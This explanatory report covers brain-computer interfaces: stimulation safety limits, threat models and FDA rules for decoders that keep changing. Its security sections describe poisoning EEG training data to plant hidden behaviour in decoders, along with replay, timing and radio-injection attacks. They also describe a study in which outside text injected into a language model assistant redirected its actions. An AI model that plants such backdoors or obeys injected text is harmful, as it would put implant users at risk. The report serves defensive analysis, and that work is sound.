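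The FDA concluded that the trial could not show whether adaptive stimulation works better than continuous stimulation, and approved adaptive stimulation as an option for carefully selected patients. That seems fair. In the eight-patient study, six people chose to stay on adaptive stimulation, but they too knew which type they were receiving. NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) describes better results from a more personalised system, but the study was so small that it needs repeating.

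### Limits that the model cannot change

A stimulation limit restricts the implant's output and is enforced by something other than the software that requests the stimulation. The simplest is an amplitude cap, which sets the highest current the implant will deliver. An amplitude cap is not enough alone, because a long, weak pulse can carry as much charge as a short, strong one. A charge cap covers both by limiting current multiplied by pulse length. Dividing the charge by the electrode's area gives the charge density, which is higher on a small electrode than on a large one for the same charge.

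*Benchtop and bedside validation of a low-cost programmable cortical stimulator* describes a stimulator, built for research on two-way BCIs, that calculates the charge density of each stimulation the user requests. If the density exceeds 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the stimulator locks until the user requests a lower one. The first deep brain stimulator approved in the United States used the same threshold.

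Charge balance is a different kind of protection. After each pulse, the stimulator sends an equal charge back the other way, so that the net charge is zero:

∫ *I*(*t*) d*t* = 0 over each cycle.

Charge left over from a stimulation pulse can drive chemical reactions that corrode the electrode and injure the tissue around it. Designers can enforce charge balance in hardware, for example with a capacitor that blocks steady current, so that a model cannot deliver an unbalanced pulse.

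A limit on the rate of change caps how quickly the current can move between permitted values. Patients can feel a fast change as tingling even if both the old and the new current are comfortable. Slow ramps also reduce the effect of errors. If a burst of noise causes a controller error for five seconds, a ramp that takes two and a half minutes barely changes the current, whereas the faster mode could reach its limit.

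Software can also freeze. A watchdog timer is a separate clock that the controller has to reset at short intervals. If the timer runs out, the device restarts or switches to a fallback mode. This catches a controller that has stopped, but one that is still running and producing wrong output will keep resetting the timer. Detecting this fault requires another check, such as whether the sensed signal is plausible or whether the current has stayed at its upper limit for hours.

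The best fallback depends on the patient. For adaptive deep brain stimulation, it is continuous stimulation at a fixed level that the clinician has programmed in advance. Switching the stimulation off would be worse because symptoms can rebound. An implant that provides artificial touch can usually just stop, though its user will then have no feeling in the robotic hand.

Patients can also trigger the fallback by pausing the adaptive mode on their handset. During the set-up phase of ADAPT-PD, 25 participants had the adaptive mode paused to deal with side effects. A pause button only helps someone who notices a problem and can press it. According to the FDA, Medtronic's system is off limits to patients who can't operate the handset and have nobody to help them, but many people who need a BCI are paralysed. A paralysed user therefore needs a way to stop stimulation that does not depend on the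 decoder, such as a switch controlled by breath or eye movement, and a carer who can also use it. Neither would have been much help to the elated woman who bought a boat, because she would have seen no reason to stop.

### Shannon's relation

Charge caps go back to animal experiments in which researchers stimulated nervous tissue and then examined it for damage. In 1992 Robert Shannon, who worked on hearing implants, summarised the results in one equation:

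log *D* = *k* − log *Q*.

*Q* is the charge, in microcoulombs, delivered in one phase of a pulse, the part in which current flows in a single direction. *D* is the charge density in microcoulombs per square centimetre per phase, and the logarithms are to base 10. Rearranging gives *k* = log(*D* × *Q*), so *k* rises with either the charge or its density. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* puts the boundary between safe and damaging stimulation at a *k* between 1.5 and 2.0. Many engineers use 1.85, as *Stimulus waveform design for decreasing charge and increasing stimulation selectivity* does for a retinal implant.

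An ordinary therapeutic setting shows how the equation works. In the slower mode of ADAPT-PD, the average current was 2.5 milliamperes and the average pulse lasted 68.7 microseconds. A standard clinical electrode has a contact area of 0.06 square centimetres, according to *Hypothalamic Deep Brain Stimulation Reduces Weight Gain in an Obesity-Animal Model*. Then:

- *Q* = 2.5 mA × 68.7 μs ≈ 0.172 μC
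- *D* = 0.172 μC ÷ 0.06 cm² ≈ 2.86 μC/cm²
- *k* = log(2.86 × 0.172) ≈ −0.31

The result is far below even the cautious end of the boundary, and the charge density is a small fraction of the 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre at which the research stimulator locks. The calculation is approximate because it combines averages from many patients, some of whom had leads with smaller contacts. *Acute unilateral DBS of the basolateral amygdala does not affect motricity*, a 2026 study in rats, cites an average charge density of 7.2 for people with Parkinson's disease, which is two and a half times the figure here but still well under the stimulator's limit.

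Shannon's relation is a rough guide. It describes flat platinum discs on the surface of the brain, and the Barostim tests found no stimulation damage from a coated electrode at charge densities above the predicted boundary. The relation also leaves out pulse rate and daily hours of stimulation, both of which a model might control. *NeurostimML*, a 2024 paper that uses machine learning to predict tissue damage, points out that judgements of safety still rest on a limited set of experiments.

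The equation is even less informative about the tiny electrodes that penetrate the cortex to produce artificial touch. The best human evidence on these electrodes comes from five people who had them implanted for a combined 27 years and received more than 170 million pulses. Xing and colleagues report 53 occasions on which a sensation continued after stimulation ended. Most lasted less than ten seconds, the longest lasted about nine and a half minutes, and none was painful. But researchers supervised these sessions closely and had set limits and stopping rules beforehand, so the results don't show what would happen if a model stimulated somebody all day at home.

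### Do hard limits make the model's errors harmless?

The model probably still matters when the implant enforces a charge cap, even though the cap may keep the current too weak to injure the brain if the decoder makes errors or an attacker takes it over.

The ADAPT-PD trial shows the mistake in this argument. During the set-up phase, 39 of 70 participants had at least one stimulation-related adverse event. Sixteen had involuntary movements, four felt dizzy and one had an altered state of consciousness. Clinicians resolved most of the trial's stimulation-related events by reprogramming the device, changing modes or pausing the adaptive mode, which suggests that the current caused them by affecting brain function, not by damaging tissue. The set-up figures make the therapy sound worse than it was, because clinicians were still trying out settings and counted any complaint that needed reprogramming.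 But 17 of 60 participants still had a stimulation-related event during the evaluation that followed. One participant had a stimulation-related impulse-control disorder before the adaptive phase began.

A tissue-damage limit therefore prevents one kind of injury but cannot rule out the others, because stimulation below the limit must still affect the brain to work as a treatment.

The functional effects of stimulation vary with the exact position of the lead, so clinicians have to set limits on them by testing each patient. They raise the current at each contact in small steps until symptoms improve and then until side effects appear. According to Stanslaski and colleagues, clinicians in ADAPT-PD set the upper limit while the patient was off medication, at the highest current that controlled symptoms with as few side effects as possible. They set the lower limit while the patient was on medication,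 at the lowest current that still gave acceptable control. In the slower mode, the lower and upper limits averaged 2.1 and 3.0 milliamperes. The functional upper limit was only half a milliampere above the average current, a much tighter bound than Shannon's equation gives.

The argument for hard limits is much stronger when the clinician has already tested both ends of the range. At worst, an error-prone controller can then hold the patient at a current within that range that is wrong for the moment, which may leave him stiff for an afternoon.

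Tests in the clinic can miss changes in mood. Slurred speech can appear within minutes, but a patient may take a week to become manic. A range that looked safe in the clinic may still affect mood, so the patient and someone who lives with her need to report on it over several weeks. The currents that cause side effects can also change over the years. *Atrophy and Other Potential Factors Affecting Long Term Deep Brain Stimulation Response* describes three patients in whom this happened unexpectedly, so clinicians need to repeat the tests.

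Limits on individual electrodes can also fail when a model chooses patterns instead of a single current, because every electrode could stay within its own limit while the combination produced a sensation or movement that no one had predicted. An implant with ten electrodes, each with five permitted levels, has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible combinations. Testing each for ten seconds would take about three years nonstop, and would still miss effects that depend on the order of the patterns. A safer rule is to let the model choose only from patterns that this user has already tried, with a cap on the total charge across all the electrodes.

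### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

A narrow range limits the benefit of adaptation. If *L* equals *U*, the controller can't adjust the stimulation at all, and the patient is back on continuous stimulation. A man whose symptoms change a lot over the day might need more current in the evening than his neurologist allowed for at a morning appointment.

The evidence from Parkinson's disease only modestly supports this objection. Participants using the slower mode in ADAPT-PD gained an average of 1.3 good hours a day with a range just 0.9 milliamperes wide. Limits can also protect the benefit. Some earlier studies let the current fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms occasionally returned, so ADAPT-PD used a lower limit high enough to keep the therapy working. But the trial did not compare narrow ranges with wide ones, so it can't show how much a wider range would have added.

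There is little reason to let a controller go beyond the tested range unless adaptation clearly beats a fixed setting within it. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a controller that responded to the length of bursts in the brain signal. It reduced freezing while walking, but only about as well as continuous stimulation at the same pulse rate.

The objection has more force for artificial touch and sight, which depend on variety. A blind user gains little from a visual implant that can show only 20 approved patterns. Designers can recover some of the loss by making each pulse more efficient. In a computer simulation of a retinal implant, *Stimulus waveform design* found that changing the pulse's shape moved the stimulus from Shannon's damage zone into the safe one. Designers can also let the model try new patterns in supervised sessions and add the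 good ones to the user's library.

In either case, the model should not be able to widen its own range. If a controller spends most of the day at its upper limit, the patient may need more current, or a sensor may be picking up his heartbeat. The implant can't easily distinguish the two, so it should keep to the limit and notify the clinic so that someone can examine him.

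## Threat models for AI-coupled brain interfaces

A stimulation limit protects a patient from a faulty model, but not from someone who can change the limit. That risk depends on who might want to change the limit and how they could get access. Designers answer these questions in a threat model, and several research groups have proposed at least parts of one for BCIs.

### What a threat model has to name

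Designers begin a threat model by listing the assets, the things a patient must not lose. For a brain implant, these include the therapy, the ability to speak or move through the device, the recordings, and the patient's own judgement. The designers then identify the adversaries, estimate their skill and motives, and work out how they could reach each asset. They also state their assumptions and the risks they have decided to accept.

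Security assumptions should be written down because they can stop being true. The design of early-2000s defibrillators makes sense if their designers assumed that nobody hostile would bring a transmitter within a few centimetres of the patient. That assumption no longer protected anyone once manufacturers adopted radios that worked across a room. If it had been written down, an engineer choosing the new radio would have had a reason to check whether it still held. The magnet response of defibrillators is an example of an accepted risk, which doctors tolerate because ambulance crews need the feature.

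A rough rule helps to decide which adversaries to take seriously. If an attack is worth *V* to the attacker, succeeds with probability *s*, and costs *C* in money, effort and risk of arrest, it is attractive when

*sV* > *C*.

*V* can be something other than money, such as enjoyment, which was apparently the only motive of the people who filled an epilepsy website with flashing images in 2008. The rule is crude, but it shows why a threat model for one patient may be wrong for another with the same implant.

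### The Yale model

In the Yale study *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025), Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues imagine an average patient with a modern wireless implant and sort the threats by the four access routes in CVSS, the scoring system for vulnerabilities. Physical access means handling the device, which is hard once it is implanted. Local access is a direct connection, for example through the patient's paired phone. Adjacent access comes from another machine on the same local network, and network access can come from anywhere in the world. They expect average patients to face mainly opportunists with little skill.

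Its recommendations are sensible. Makers should deliver updates without surgery, check each one for tampering, and let the implant return to a stable version if an update fails. They should encrypt data that leaves the brain. Patients should be able to turn off the wireless connection and remove devices they no longer trust. The most useful recommendation is to separate the login that reads data from the login that changes settings, so that a daughter could check on her father's implant without being able to change its settings.

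The Yale model has no clear place for a stranger with a radio a few metres away, who is the attacker in most published demonstrations on implants. It limits "adjacent" access to machines on the same network. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, also counts short-range radio such as Bluetooth as adjacent, and CISA scored the Conexus flaws that way.

According to its abstract, the paper also predicts how likely each kind of threat is, but its tables contain no likelihoods. Any numbers would have been guesses, since nobody knows how many attacks on implants go unnoticed. Even so, a small company needs at least a ranking to decide what to fix first. The paper advises makers to start with network and adjacent routes if the implant has them. This advice accounts for how many people could attack, but not for how many would want to.

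Another table wrongly marks malicious software updates and unauthorised changes of settings as unique to BCIs. Halperin's group changed a defibrillator's settings in 2008, and the Yale paper's own reference list includes a 2018 Wired report about malware on a pacemaker. The error matters because a BCI company that believed the table would ignore the best evidence it has.

The claim that seven leading BCI products on the market lacked encryption is also weaker than it looks. It comes from a 2020 survey that compared published designs with a new research chip. Medtronic and NeuroPace were among the seven, but most of the others were laboratory designs or prototypes, so the survey can't show what companies sell today. It also listed encryption as a task for the implant's processor, so it could have missed a device that encrypts its traffic in a separate radio chip.

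The paper's threat model reasonably starts with an average patient, but it doesn't cover the attack on millions of users at once that the paper also warns about. Someone who corrupts an update server isn't singling out an average patient and is probably more skilled than an opportunist. The paper also calls attacks on machine-learning models the primary risk to BCIs, but its table of threats by access route has no row for them.

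### Two surveys of the whole system

*Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2019) divides a two-way BCI into five phases. When a paralysed man moves a cursor, his brain produces a signal, electrodes pick it up, electronics turn it into numbers, a decoder infers what he meant, and an application moves the cursor. Stimulation goes through the same phases in the opposite direction, from an application's goal to current in the tissue. Earlier versions of this cycle covered only recording.

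Examining each phase separately reveals attacks that a list of network routes would miss. In the first phase, for instance, an attacker can extract private information by showing the user selected images. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers showed people pictures connected with PINs, bank cards and birth months while a consumer headset recorded their brain responses. The responses typically revealed 10 to 20% of the hidden information, and at most about 43%.

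López Bernal and colleagues also add physical and mental safety to the usual security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is an improvement for devices with write access. If an AI model chooses a harmful stimulation level from valid data and the implant delivers it exactly as requested, an engineer could argue that the three older properties are intact.

Much of the survey is reasoning. It marks which attacks and effects come from the literature and which are its own additions. Many are additions, especially for stimulation, where the survey found no existing classification of attacks to build on.

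In the 2026 review that recommended signed firmware, Bagley and colleagues call this survey the closest predecessor to their own. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) describes the newer review as the most recent and comprehensive. Bagley's group redraws the cycle as a line because the circular diagram can hide places where outsiders can enter. The line includes chip factories, delivery warehouses, cloud servers, the stores from which devices fetch new models, and the user's own thinking. The group also considers combined attacks, such as factory tampering that makes a later attack easier.

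This review is useful for finding threats a company has overlooked. It is much less help in deciding which to address first, because it describes hardly any specific patients or attackers, and a company with 40 employees can't defend against everything on the list. The evidence is also uneven, since researchers have demonstrated some of the attacks on BCIs and others only on ordinary computers. Bagley's group knows of no published case in which anyone reconstructed private neural data by repeatedly querying a system, but calls such attacks inevitable. It also reports that BCIs have no agreed set of defences comparable to TLS, the standard that protects web traffic.

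### Evidence from headsets and simulations

The broadest recent experimental work is on headsets that record brain activity through the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and colleagues (2026) built a tool for testing BCI security and reported 17 new attacks in *NERVE Attacks*. They group attacks into five classes: forging a brain signal, shifting its timing so that the model misses it, replaying an old recording, exploiting unprotected links and files, and hiding unwanted behaviour in the model.

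*Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes a team's main demonstration, which used a computer game from the 2024 Cybathlon, a competition for people with disabilities who use assistive technology. A player controls a cursor, a wheelchair and a robotic arm that works an ice machine. It reports that the team took over all three tasks in about eight seconds, and that a wrong classification tipped the arm over in the ice-machine task. Madhavapeddy adds that nobody has published a defence against the timing attacks, and that a protection his group proposed in 2022 covers only the conventional software.

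These results did not come from attacks on implants, and how well they transfer to implants probably depends on the class of attack. Hidden behaviour in a model is a software problem and has little to do with where the electrodes are. Replay works on any link that accepts old messages, and the Leuven team had already demonstrated it on an implanted neurostimulator. Forging a convincing signal should be harder with an implant, because the attacker would need to know what that person's electrodes normally record and get the false signal past the implant's own electronics.

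Bagley's group also describes an attack that depends heavily on the hardware. Researchers used radio to insert false signals into EEG equipment from about three metres away, even through walls, because the wires to the electrodes picked up the transmission. An implant's leads are under the skin or inside the skull, so the attack might have a different range against an implant, or might not work at all.

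The term "neural cyberattacks" comes from López Bernal's group, which introduced two such attacks in *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling* (2020) and extended the list to eight in *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2021). Their names, such as "neural flooding" and "neural jamming", are modeled on those of attacks on computer networks. The attacks are simulations in which an attacker excites or silences chosen neurons and the program measures how the activity of the rest changes. Today's clinical electrodes are far less precise than that, and a change in the firing of a simulated network doesn't show what a person would feel or do. The work may be useful for planning if implants ever reach that precision, but it isn't evidence that anyone could do this to a patient now.

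### What AI changes

Brain recordings for training a BCI decoder are expensive to collect, so many developers start with public datasets or a model somebody else has trained, then adapt the decoder to each user. Bagley's group cites experiments in which tampering with a small share of EEG training data gave a model hidden behaviour without changing its ordinary accuracy. In one experiment, the behaviour appeared only after the developer had adapted the model to a new user. A company could therefore find nothing wrong with the user's own data, pass its accuracy tests and still ship a corrupted decoder. It also needs to know where its training data came from.

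Models also change more often than firmware. Brain signals drift with medication, sleep, disease and the condition of the electrodes, so decoders need regular retraining, and each new version gives attackers another chance to tamper with the model during delivery. Signing protects the model between the company and the implant, but it doesn't help if the model was already bad when the company signed it.

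Personalized models also make tampering harder to detect. If every patient receives identical firmware, the company can publish a fingerprint of each release, and anyone can check a patient's copy against it. A decoder trained on one patient's brain activity matches no one else's, so this check wouldn't reveal a version altered just for that patient. The best answer may be to keep the shared code separate, so that people can still compare it, and to test the personalized part against the patient's earlier recordings before the implant accepts it.

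Some developers want to connect a decoder to a language model that sends messages or makes payments. The language model also reads emails and web pages, which strangers may have written. In tests with recorded EEG and harmless stand-in tools, *Brain-Prompt Injection* (Tai, 2026) found that outside text could change what such an assistant did while the brain signal looked normal. Tracking where each piece of text came from blocked these cases. Another defence required a second brain signal to confirm each command. At its strictest setting, no false command got through in the test, but only about 15% of genuine ones seem to have done so, which is too few for conversation.

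AI also makes flaws easier to find, which lowers *C* in the rule above. Madhavapeddy's group found more than 300 flaws in the software of consumer headsets in 2022. He now reports that language models can supply the neuroscience an attacker lacks and will also search code for weaknesses.

Device makers can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws, and a company that checks its code before release may benefit more than attackers do. Devices already in patients are harder to protect because repairs can be slow. Medtronic took more than two years to patch some of its defibrillators, and the delay was not in finding the flaw. If AI cuts the search for flaws from months to days but repairs still take years, patients will spend more time with a weakness that somebody knows about.

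### Recordings that later models may decode

Later decoders may extract more from stored recordings, so Bagley's group argues that a company should decide how long to keep data based on what models may be able to infer from it at the end of that period.

Some of this inference is already possible. *BrainPhone* (2026) reports an attack, tested on 20 participants, that used raw data from a 14-channel consumer headset to infer which digits people were saying or hearing, as well as their gender and identity. Headsets also pick up facial muscle activity during speech, so some of the information about spoken digits may not come from the brain, but a thief could use it either way. Digits are a small, fixed set, so identifying them is much easier than reading whatever a person happens to be thinking.

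Brain data can identify a person even after her name is removed. Bagley's group cites studies that recognised people from their brain activity across different tasks, and from the muscle signals that control a prosthetic hand. A patient can't change these signals the way she can change a leaked password. *When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) reports that a model trained to recognise emotions kept enough personal detail in its internal data for a second model to pick the right person out of 15 about 48% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. The recordings came from different sessions, so the match didn't depend on the conditions of one day. Picking one person out of a million would be much harder.

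The most reliable protection against data theft is to store less data. If a company deletes raw recordings after 30 days, a breach in the tenth year exposes about a 120th of what it would if the company had kept everything. But deletion also removes old recordings that engineers use to retrain decoders and investigate accidents. The company can keep a log of stimulation and settings for years, because it takes up little space and reveals much less than the recordings.

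### When nobody is attacking

A model can harm its user without any help from an attacker, and Bindra's study is a useful warning about how a company might miss this. It tested whether a mathematical certificate of robustness says anything about a decoder's actual behaviour. Let *m*(*x*) be the decoder's output scores for a brain signal *x*, and *δ* a disturbance no larger than *ε*. The certificate guarantees that

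‖*m*(*x* + *δ*) − *m*(*x*)‖ ≤ *Lε*,

where *L* is an upper bound on the decoder's sensitivity. In words, a small disturbance can't move the scores very far. But the decoder picks whichever option has the highest score, so its choice is guaranteed only if the leading score is ahead by more than about √2*Lε*. The calculated *L* was so large that not one decision met that test, for any disturbance above zero. The certificate was true and told the engineers nothing they needed.

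The decoder chose among four imagined movements and was right about 59% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Small deliberate disturbances cut its accuracy by 26 percentage points, and the certificate still passed for all nine people. Without an attacker, strong noise in one frequency band cut accuracy by 32 points, and losing half the channels cut it by 29. The noise was heavy, so this doesn't mean that random noise is as efficient as an attack. Bindra used a loose certificate, and a tighter one might do better. The data came from two public EEG collections, not from implants.

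The same study also found that training a model to preserve the shape of the brain signal over time made it worse at preserving the signal's frequencies. This matters for stimulators because Medtronic's adaptive device works from the power in a frequency band. A model that cleaned up the signal before it reached the controller could preserve the signal's shape very well but distort the band power the controller relies on.

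The cause may also lie outside the device. In an example from Bagley's group, a doctor prescribes a patient a medicine that makes seizures more likely, and nobody realises that her stimulator needs new settings. The group calls this an accidental attack, but "accident" would be clearer because nobody attacks her.

In the first hour, the patient needs the implant to stay within its limits and return to a safe setting, whether a fault or an intruder is responsible. The cause matters afterwards because an intruder, unlike a loose wire, may have reached other patients, may come back, and may have changed the fallback mode too. Finding the cause is hard when the brain signal drifts because, as Bagley's group notes, tools for detecting drift can't distinguish natural change from deliberate change. Tu proposes a set procedure for clinics when something unexpected happens to a BCI user: confirm the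 event, attribute it to a cause, escalate it and record the outcome. The proposal is about clinical safety, but clinics could add deliberate interference to the causes they check for.

### A stimulator at home

Suppose a man with Parkinson's disease has a closed-loop stimulator and lives with his wife. The controller runs inside the implant and adjusts the current within a range his neurologist has tested. His phone can pause the adaptive mode, sends data to the manufacturer, and delivers a retrained controller to the implant every few months. No approved device seems to do all of this yet.

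His threat model assumes that the implant enforces its limits correctly and checks signatures, that the maker's signing key is safe, and that his phone may not be safe. The accepted risks are that someone who can touch his chest can switch the implant to its fallback mode, and that radio interference can cut off the phone for a while.

| Asset | Adversary | Required access | Worst plausible effect | Main control |
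|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right stimulation from hour to hour | Nobody: noise, a failing electrode, a new medicine | None | Days of stiffness or involuntary movement, or a slow change of mood | Tested range, signal checks, fixed-setting fallback, regular questions to him and his wife |
| The controller model | Criminal or disloyal employee | The maker's training data or update server | Wrong stimulation in many patients at once, within their ranges | Two people approve each update, a few patients get it first, the old model stays available |
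| The range | Criminal | The clinic's tablet during a session | Stimulation outside the tested range, possibly causing mania | Second approval to widen the range, a cap no programmer can raise |
| Everyday control | Relative, carer or thief | His unlocked phone | Wrong mode or level, within the range | App can't widen the range, alerts, easy return to the old setting |
| Commands to the implant | Stranger | Radio range | Drained battery, or changed settings if authentication fails | Authentication, a limit on requests that wake the radio |
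| Recordings | Data thief, or buyer of a failed company | The maker's servers or his phone | Permanent exposure of health data and whatever later models can infer | Processing inside the implant, early deletion |
| Monitoring and support | Extortionist | The maker's servers | Weeks without remote monitoring or updates | Controller and fallback work without the servers |

The worst effects of malicious stimulation include mania but not dictated thoughts. Kozai (2026), in *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, compares stimulation to putting a charge on the wires that run to every office in a building, so that everybody notices something but nobody can tell what it means. Electrodes in the brain's touch area produce buzzing or tapping, and those in the visual area produce spots of light. Stimulation this crude cannot insert a message, though it could still lead to a bout of harmful gambling.

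For this man, the first row deserves the most effort, because noise and new medicines are certain to occur at some point, while an attacker may never appear. The maker's servers come next, because they connect to many patients. An attack worth *v* per patient becomes attractive when *sNv* > *C*, where *N* is the number of patients it reaches, so attacking a route shared by 50,000 people can be worthwhile even if attacking any one of them would not be. BCIs are fairly safe from this for now because *N* is tiny, but they will lose that protection if they become widely used.

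A relative with access to the user's unlocked phone is a more likely adversary than a stranger with a radio, because the relative has a motive, is there every day, and needs no technical skill. Most of the published research is about the stranger, partly because radio attacks are an engineering problem. Authentication still belongs in the implant, since it takes little to add and attacks by strangers will become more plausible as they get cheaper, but it addresses only one of the seven rows.

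### The same implant in a head of government

If the same implant were in a prime minister, the electrodes, the software and the seven assets would be unchanged, but *V* would be much higher. A foreign intelligence service can spend years and millions on a single patient, and its method doesn't need to work on anyone else. *Ascending BCI systems deepen national security, ethical concerns* (Alexander and Chu, 2026) reports that such worries are growing as BCIs move closer to clinical and military use.

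Four rows change the most:

| Asset | New adversary and access | New worst effect | Extra control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the implant | Foreign service, close by for hours at a summit | Collapse or confusion at a chosen moment | Radio that works only on contact, no phone link |
| The controller model | Foreign service, through the maker, a supplier or a replacement part | A harmful version made for one patient | Independent testing, delivery by hand, parts picked at random from ordinary stock |
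| The range | Foreign service, through the clinic's staff or tablet | A slow change of mood that affects decisions of state | A programmer kept offline and locked away, two clinicians at every session |
| Recordings | Foreign service or political rivals | A secret diagnosis made public, or signs of fatigue and stress during negotiations | No raw recordings leave the implant |

Noise and new medicines are as likely as before, but a week of poor judgement by the prime minister now affects a whole country. The unlocked phone no longer matters without a phone link. An attack on the maker's monitoring service matters less because the prime minister no longer uses it.

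In 2007, when US vice president Dick Cheney was getting a replacement defibrillator, his cardiologist had its wireless function disabled so that terrorists could not use it against him (Medical Xpress, *Cheney reveals defibrillator altered to thwart terrorists*, 2013). The decision came a year before Halperin's group published its study, so the doctor was ahead of the public evidence. Abbott later advised most patients against disabling wireless because doing so cuts off the home monitor. Both the doctor's decision and Abbott's advice can be right, since a vice president has doctors nearby all day and loses little without a home monitor, while a bus driver might lose his only early warning.

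Cutting the link has bigger drawbacks for an adaptive brain implant than for a defibrillator. The prime minister's brain signals would keep drifting, but her controller would no longer get routine updates. She would therefore need frequent visits to her neurologist, and someone could change the range at each one. She might do better with ordinary continuous stimulation, which has no model to corrupt. For the bus driver, an extra hour or so of good movement each day could easily be worth the added risk.

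Alerts are harder to handle when the patient is a prime minister. The bus driver's implant reports changes of setting to him and his wife, who can ring the clinic if he seems strangely elated. A prime minister's husband could ring the clinic too, but if her judgement is already affected, somebody may also need to stop her from signing documents. Her doctor would have to know in advance whom to tell, and that person would need the legal power to act.

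## Approving a device whose model can change

The man with Parkinson's disease in the threat-model example gets a retrained controller from the manufacturer every few months. A valid signature shows that each controller came from the manufacturer, but not that it treats him as well as the one that regulators approved. Device law handles changes by comparing them with a fixed original, which is awkward when the model is supposed to keep changing.

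### What an approval certifies

An FDA approval means that the company's evidence gives reasonable assurance that a specific device is safe and effective for a specific use. If the company changes the device, that evidence supports the new version only to the extent that the change doesn't affect safety or effectiveness.

Suppose a paralysed woman speaks through a BCI that the FDA approved with a particular decoder, tablet and cloud language model. After a year her brain signals have drifted, so the company retrains the decoder. Nobody in the original trial used the new version. The company could reasonably argue that the FDA approved a procedure for producing decoders rather than one set of parameters, because each user's decoder learns from that user's brain activity. Approval of a deep brain stimulator similarly covers a range of settings. This argument holds only while the procedure stays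 the same. If the company redesigns the model or relaxes the test that a new decoder has to pass, less of the trial evidence applies.

The woman might also replace her tablet with a phone. Her implant and decoder would stay the same, but the phone might respond more slowly or send a message before she could correct it.

Replacing the cloud model is the hardest case. In the speech interfaces described earlier, a new language model changes the score for how common a sentence is, but not the score for how well it fits the brain signal. The same brain activity can then produce a different sentence, even though nothing in the woman's head has changed. If another company runs the language model, the BCI maker may not control when this happens. Its contract can require a fixed version, but AI companies retire old models long before implants are removed.

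### From a first trial to a sale

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and a device's class largely determines its route to market, according to the FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. Wilkins and colleagues expect that implanted BCIs will always be in the highest-risk class. The makers of these implants therefore need an investigational device exemption (IDE) to run trials and then premarket approval (PMA) to sell the device.

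Companies have the most freedom to change a device during the IDE stage. A sponsor needs the FDA's permission for a significant change to the design or study plan, but it can make smaller improvements in response to what it learns and tell the agency within five days. Some non-engineering changes also need permission. In October 2026, Paradromics announced that the FDA had approved an amendment that lets people join its trial even if they live more than four hours' drive from a trial site.

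A pivotal trial is the study a company relies on when it applies to sell a device. Neuralink said in November 2026 that the FDA had allowed it to start the first such trial of an implantable BCI in the United States, after more than 30 people had received its implant in earlier studies. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the FDA's permission is to test the implant, not to sell it.

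A changing model makes the results of a pivotal trial harder to interpret. If none of a trial's 60 participants suffers serious harm from a decoder error, the true rate is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. But if the company replaced the decoder twice and only the last 20 participants used the version it wants to sell, the upper bound for that version is 15%. Pooling all 60 participants is reasonable for infections and broken leads, because the surgery and electrodes stayed the same. To pool them for decoder errors, the company has to show that the three versions behave alike.

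A company with a PMA needs a further application, called a supplement, before it makes a change that affects safety or effectiveness. The largest changes require new clinical data and a review almost as thorough as the first. The FDA aims to review a significant software change in 180 days, and it has faster routes for minor ones. Even 180 days is a long time for a decoder that needs retraining every month, because the company would train five more versions before the FDA approved the first.

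Congress provided a way around this in December 2022, in the same law that added section 524B. A company can describe the changes it expects to make in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes later without a supplement. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, a plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. It can cover updates for all users as well as adaptations for one patient. The device must already be safe and effective without any of the changes.

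The test in the protocol matters most. Say a company promises to release a retrained speech decoder only if its error rate is at most one percentage point higher than that of the decoder it replaces. To measure a 3% error rate to within half a point either way, with 95% confidence, it needs about

*n* = 0.03 × 0.97 × (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 4,500 words,

assuming that the errors are independent. At 30 words a minute, that is two and a half hours of work for a paralysed user every time the company retrains the decoder. The company could use her everyday speech instead, but then nobody except her knows which words were wrong.

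### What the 2021 guidance covers

The FDA's most specific advice for BCI makers is in *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021). It covers implants that restore movement or sensation, and addresses trials and the discussions before them, but not applications to sell the device. The agency calls the advice "initial thinking".

The guidance covers stimulation in some detail. The FDA wants applicants to justify the highest current, charge density, pulse rate and duration, and to calculate the worst case from the smallest electrode. It recommends stimulating animals at the device's maximum output for up to 24 hours and then examining the tissue, followed by longer tests that reflect the planned use in patients. It also asks whether the device always completes the phase that balances the charge, because a burst that ends early can leave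 some charge behind.

Most of this advice concerns tissue damage. The adaptive stimulation trial showed that a current far below the damage threshold can still cause side effects. The FDA acknowledges that animal studies may be unsuitable for questions such as cognition, and it relies more on human trials to detect changes in behaviour. It suggests that these trials enrol patients whose carers can watch for such changes every day, and consider excluding anyone with untreated major depression. It also recommends studying BCIs in users' homes and following participants for at least a year.

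The FDA generally treats BCI software as a "major" concern, its highest level. If the software controls a wheelchair, a computer or a robotic arm, the company's risk analysis should include hazards from algorithm updates. But the FDA's main guidance on BCIs has no section on models that keep learning, and it doesn't cover headsets, or implants for epilepsy, Parkinson's disease or depression. It therefore excludes stimulators that adjust a person's mood, whose models would be among the hardest to evaluate.

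### Personal phones in the Paradromics trial

On 26 August 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that the FDA had widened the range of computers that participants can use with its experimental Connexus implant. Until then, the system had run on equipment the company supplied. Paradromics can now add compatible laptops, tablets and phones without asking permission for each new device, after a deployment and testing process agreed with the agency.

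In effect, the FDA approved a way of checking phones and let the company choose the phone. This resembles a change control plan, although such plans are part of applications to sell a device and the Connexus is still in an early feasibility study. Shryock sees the decision as part of the FDA's wider move towards flexible approvals for connected devices.

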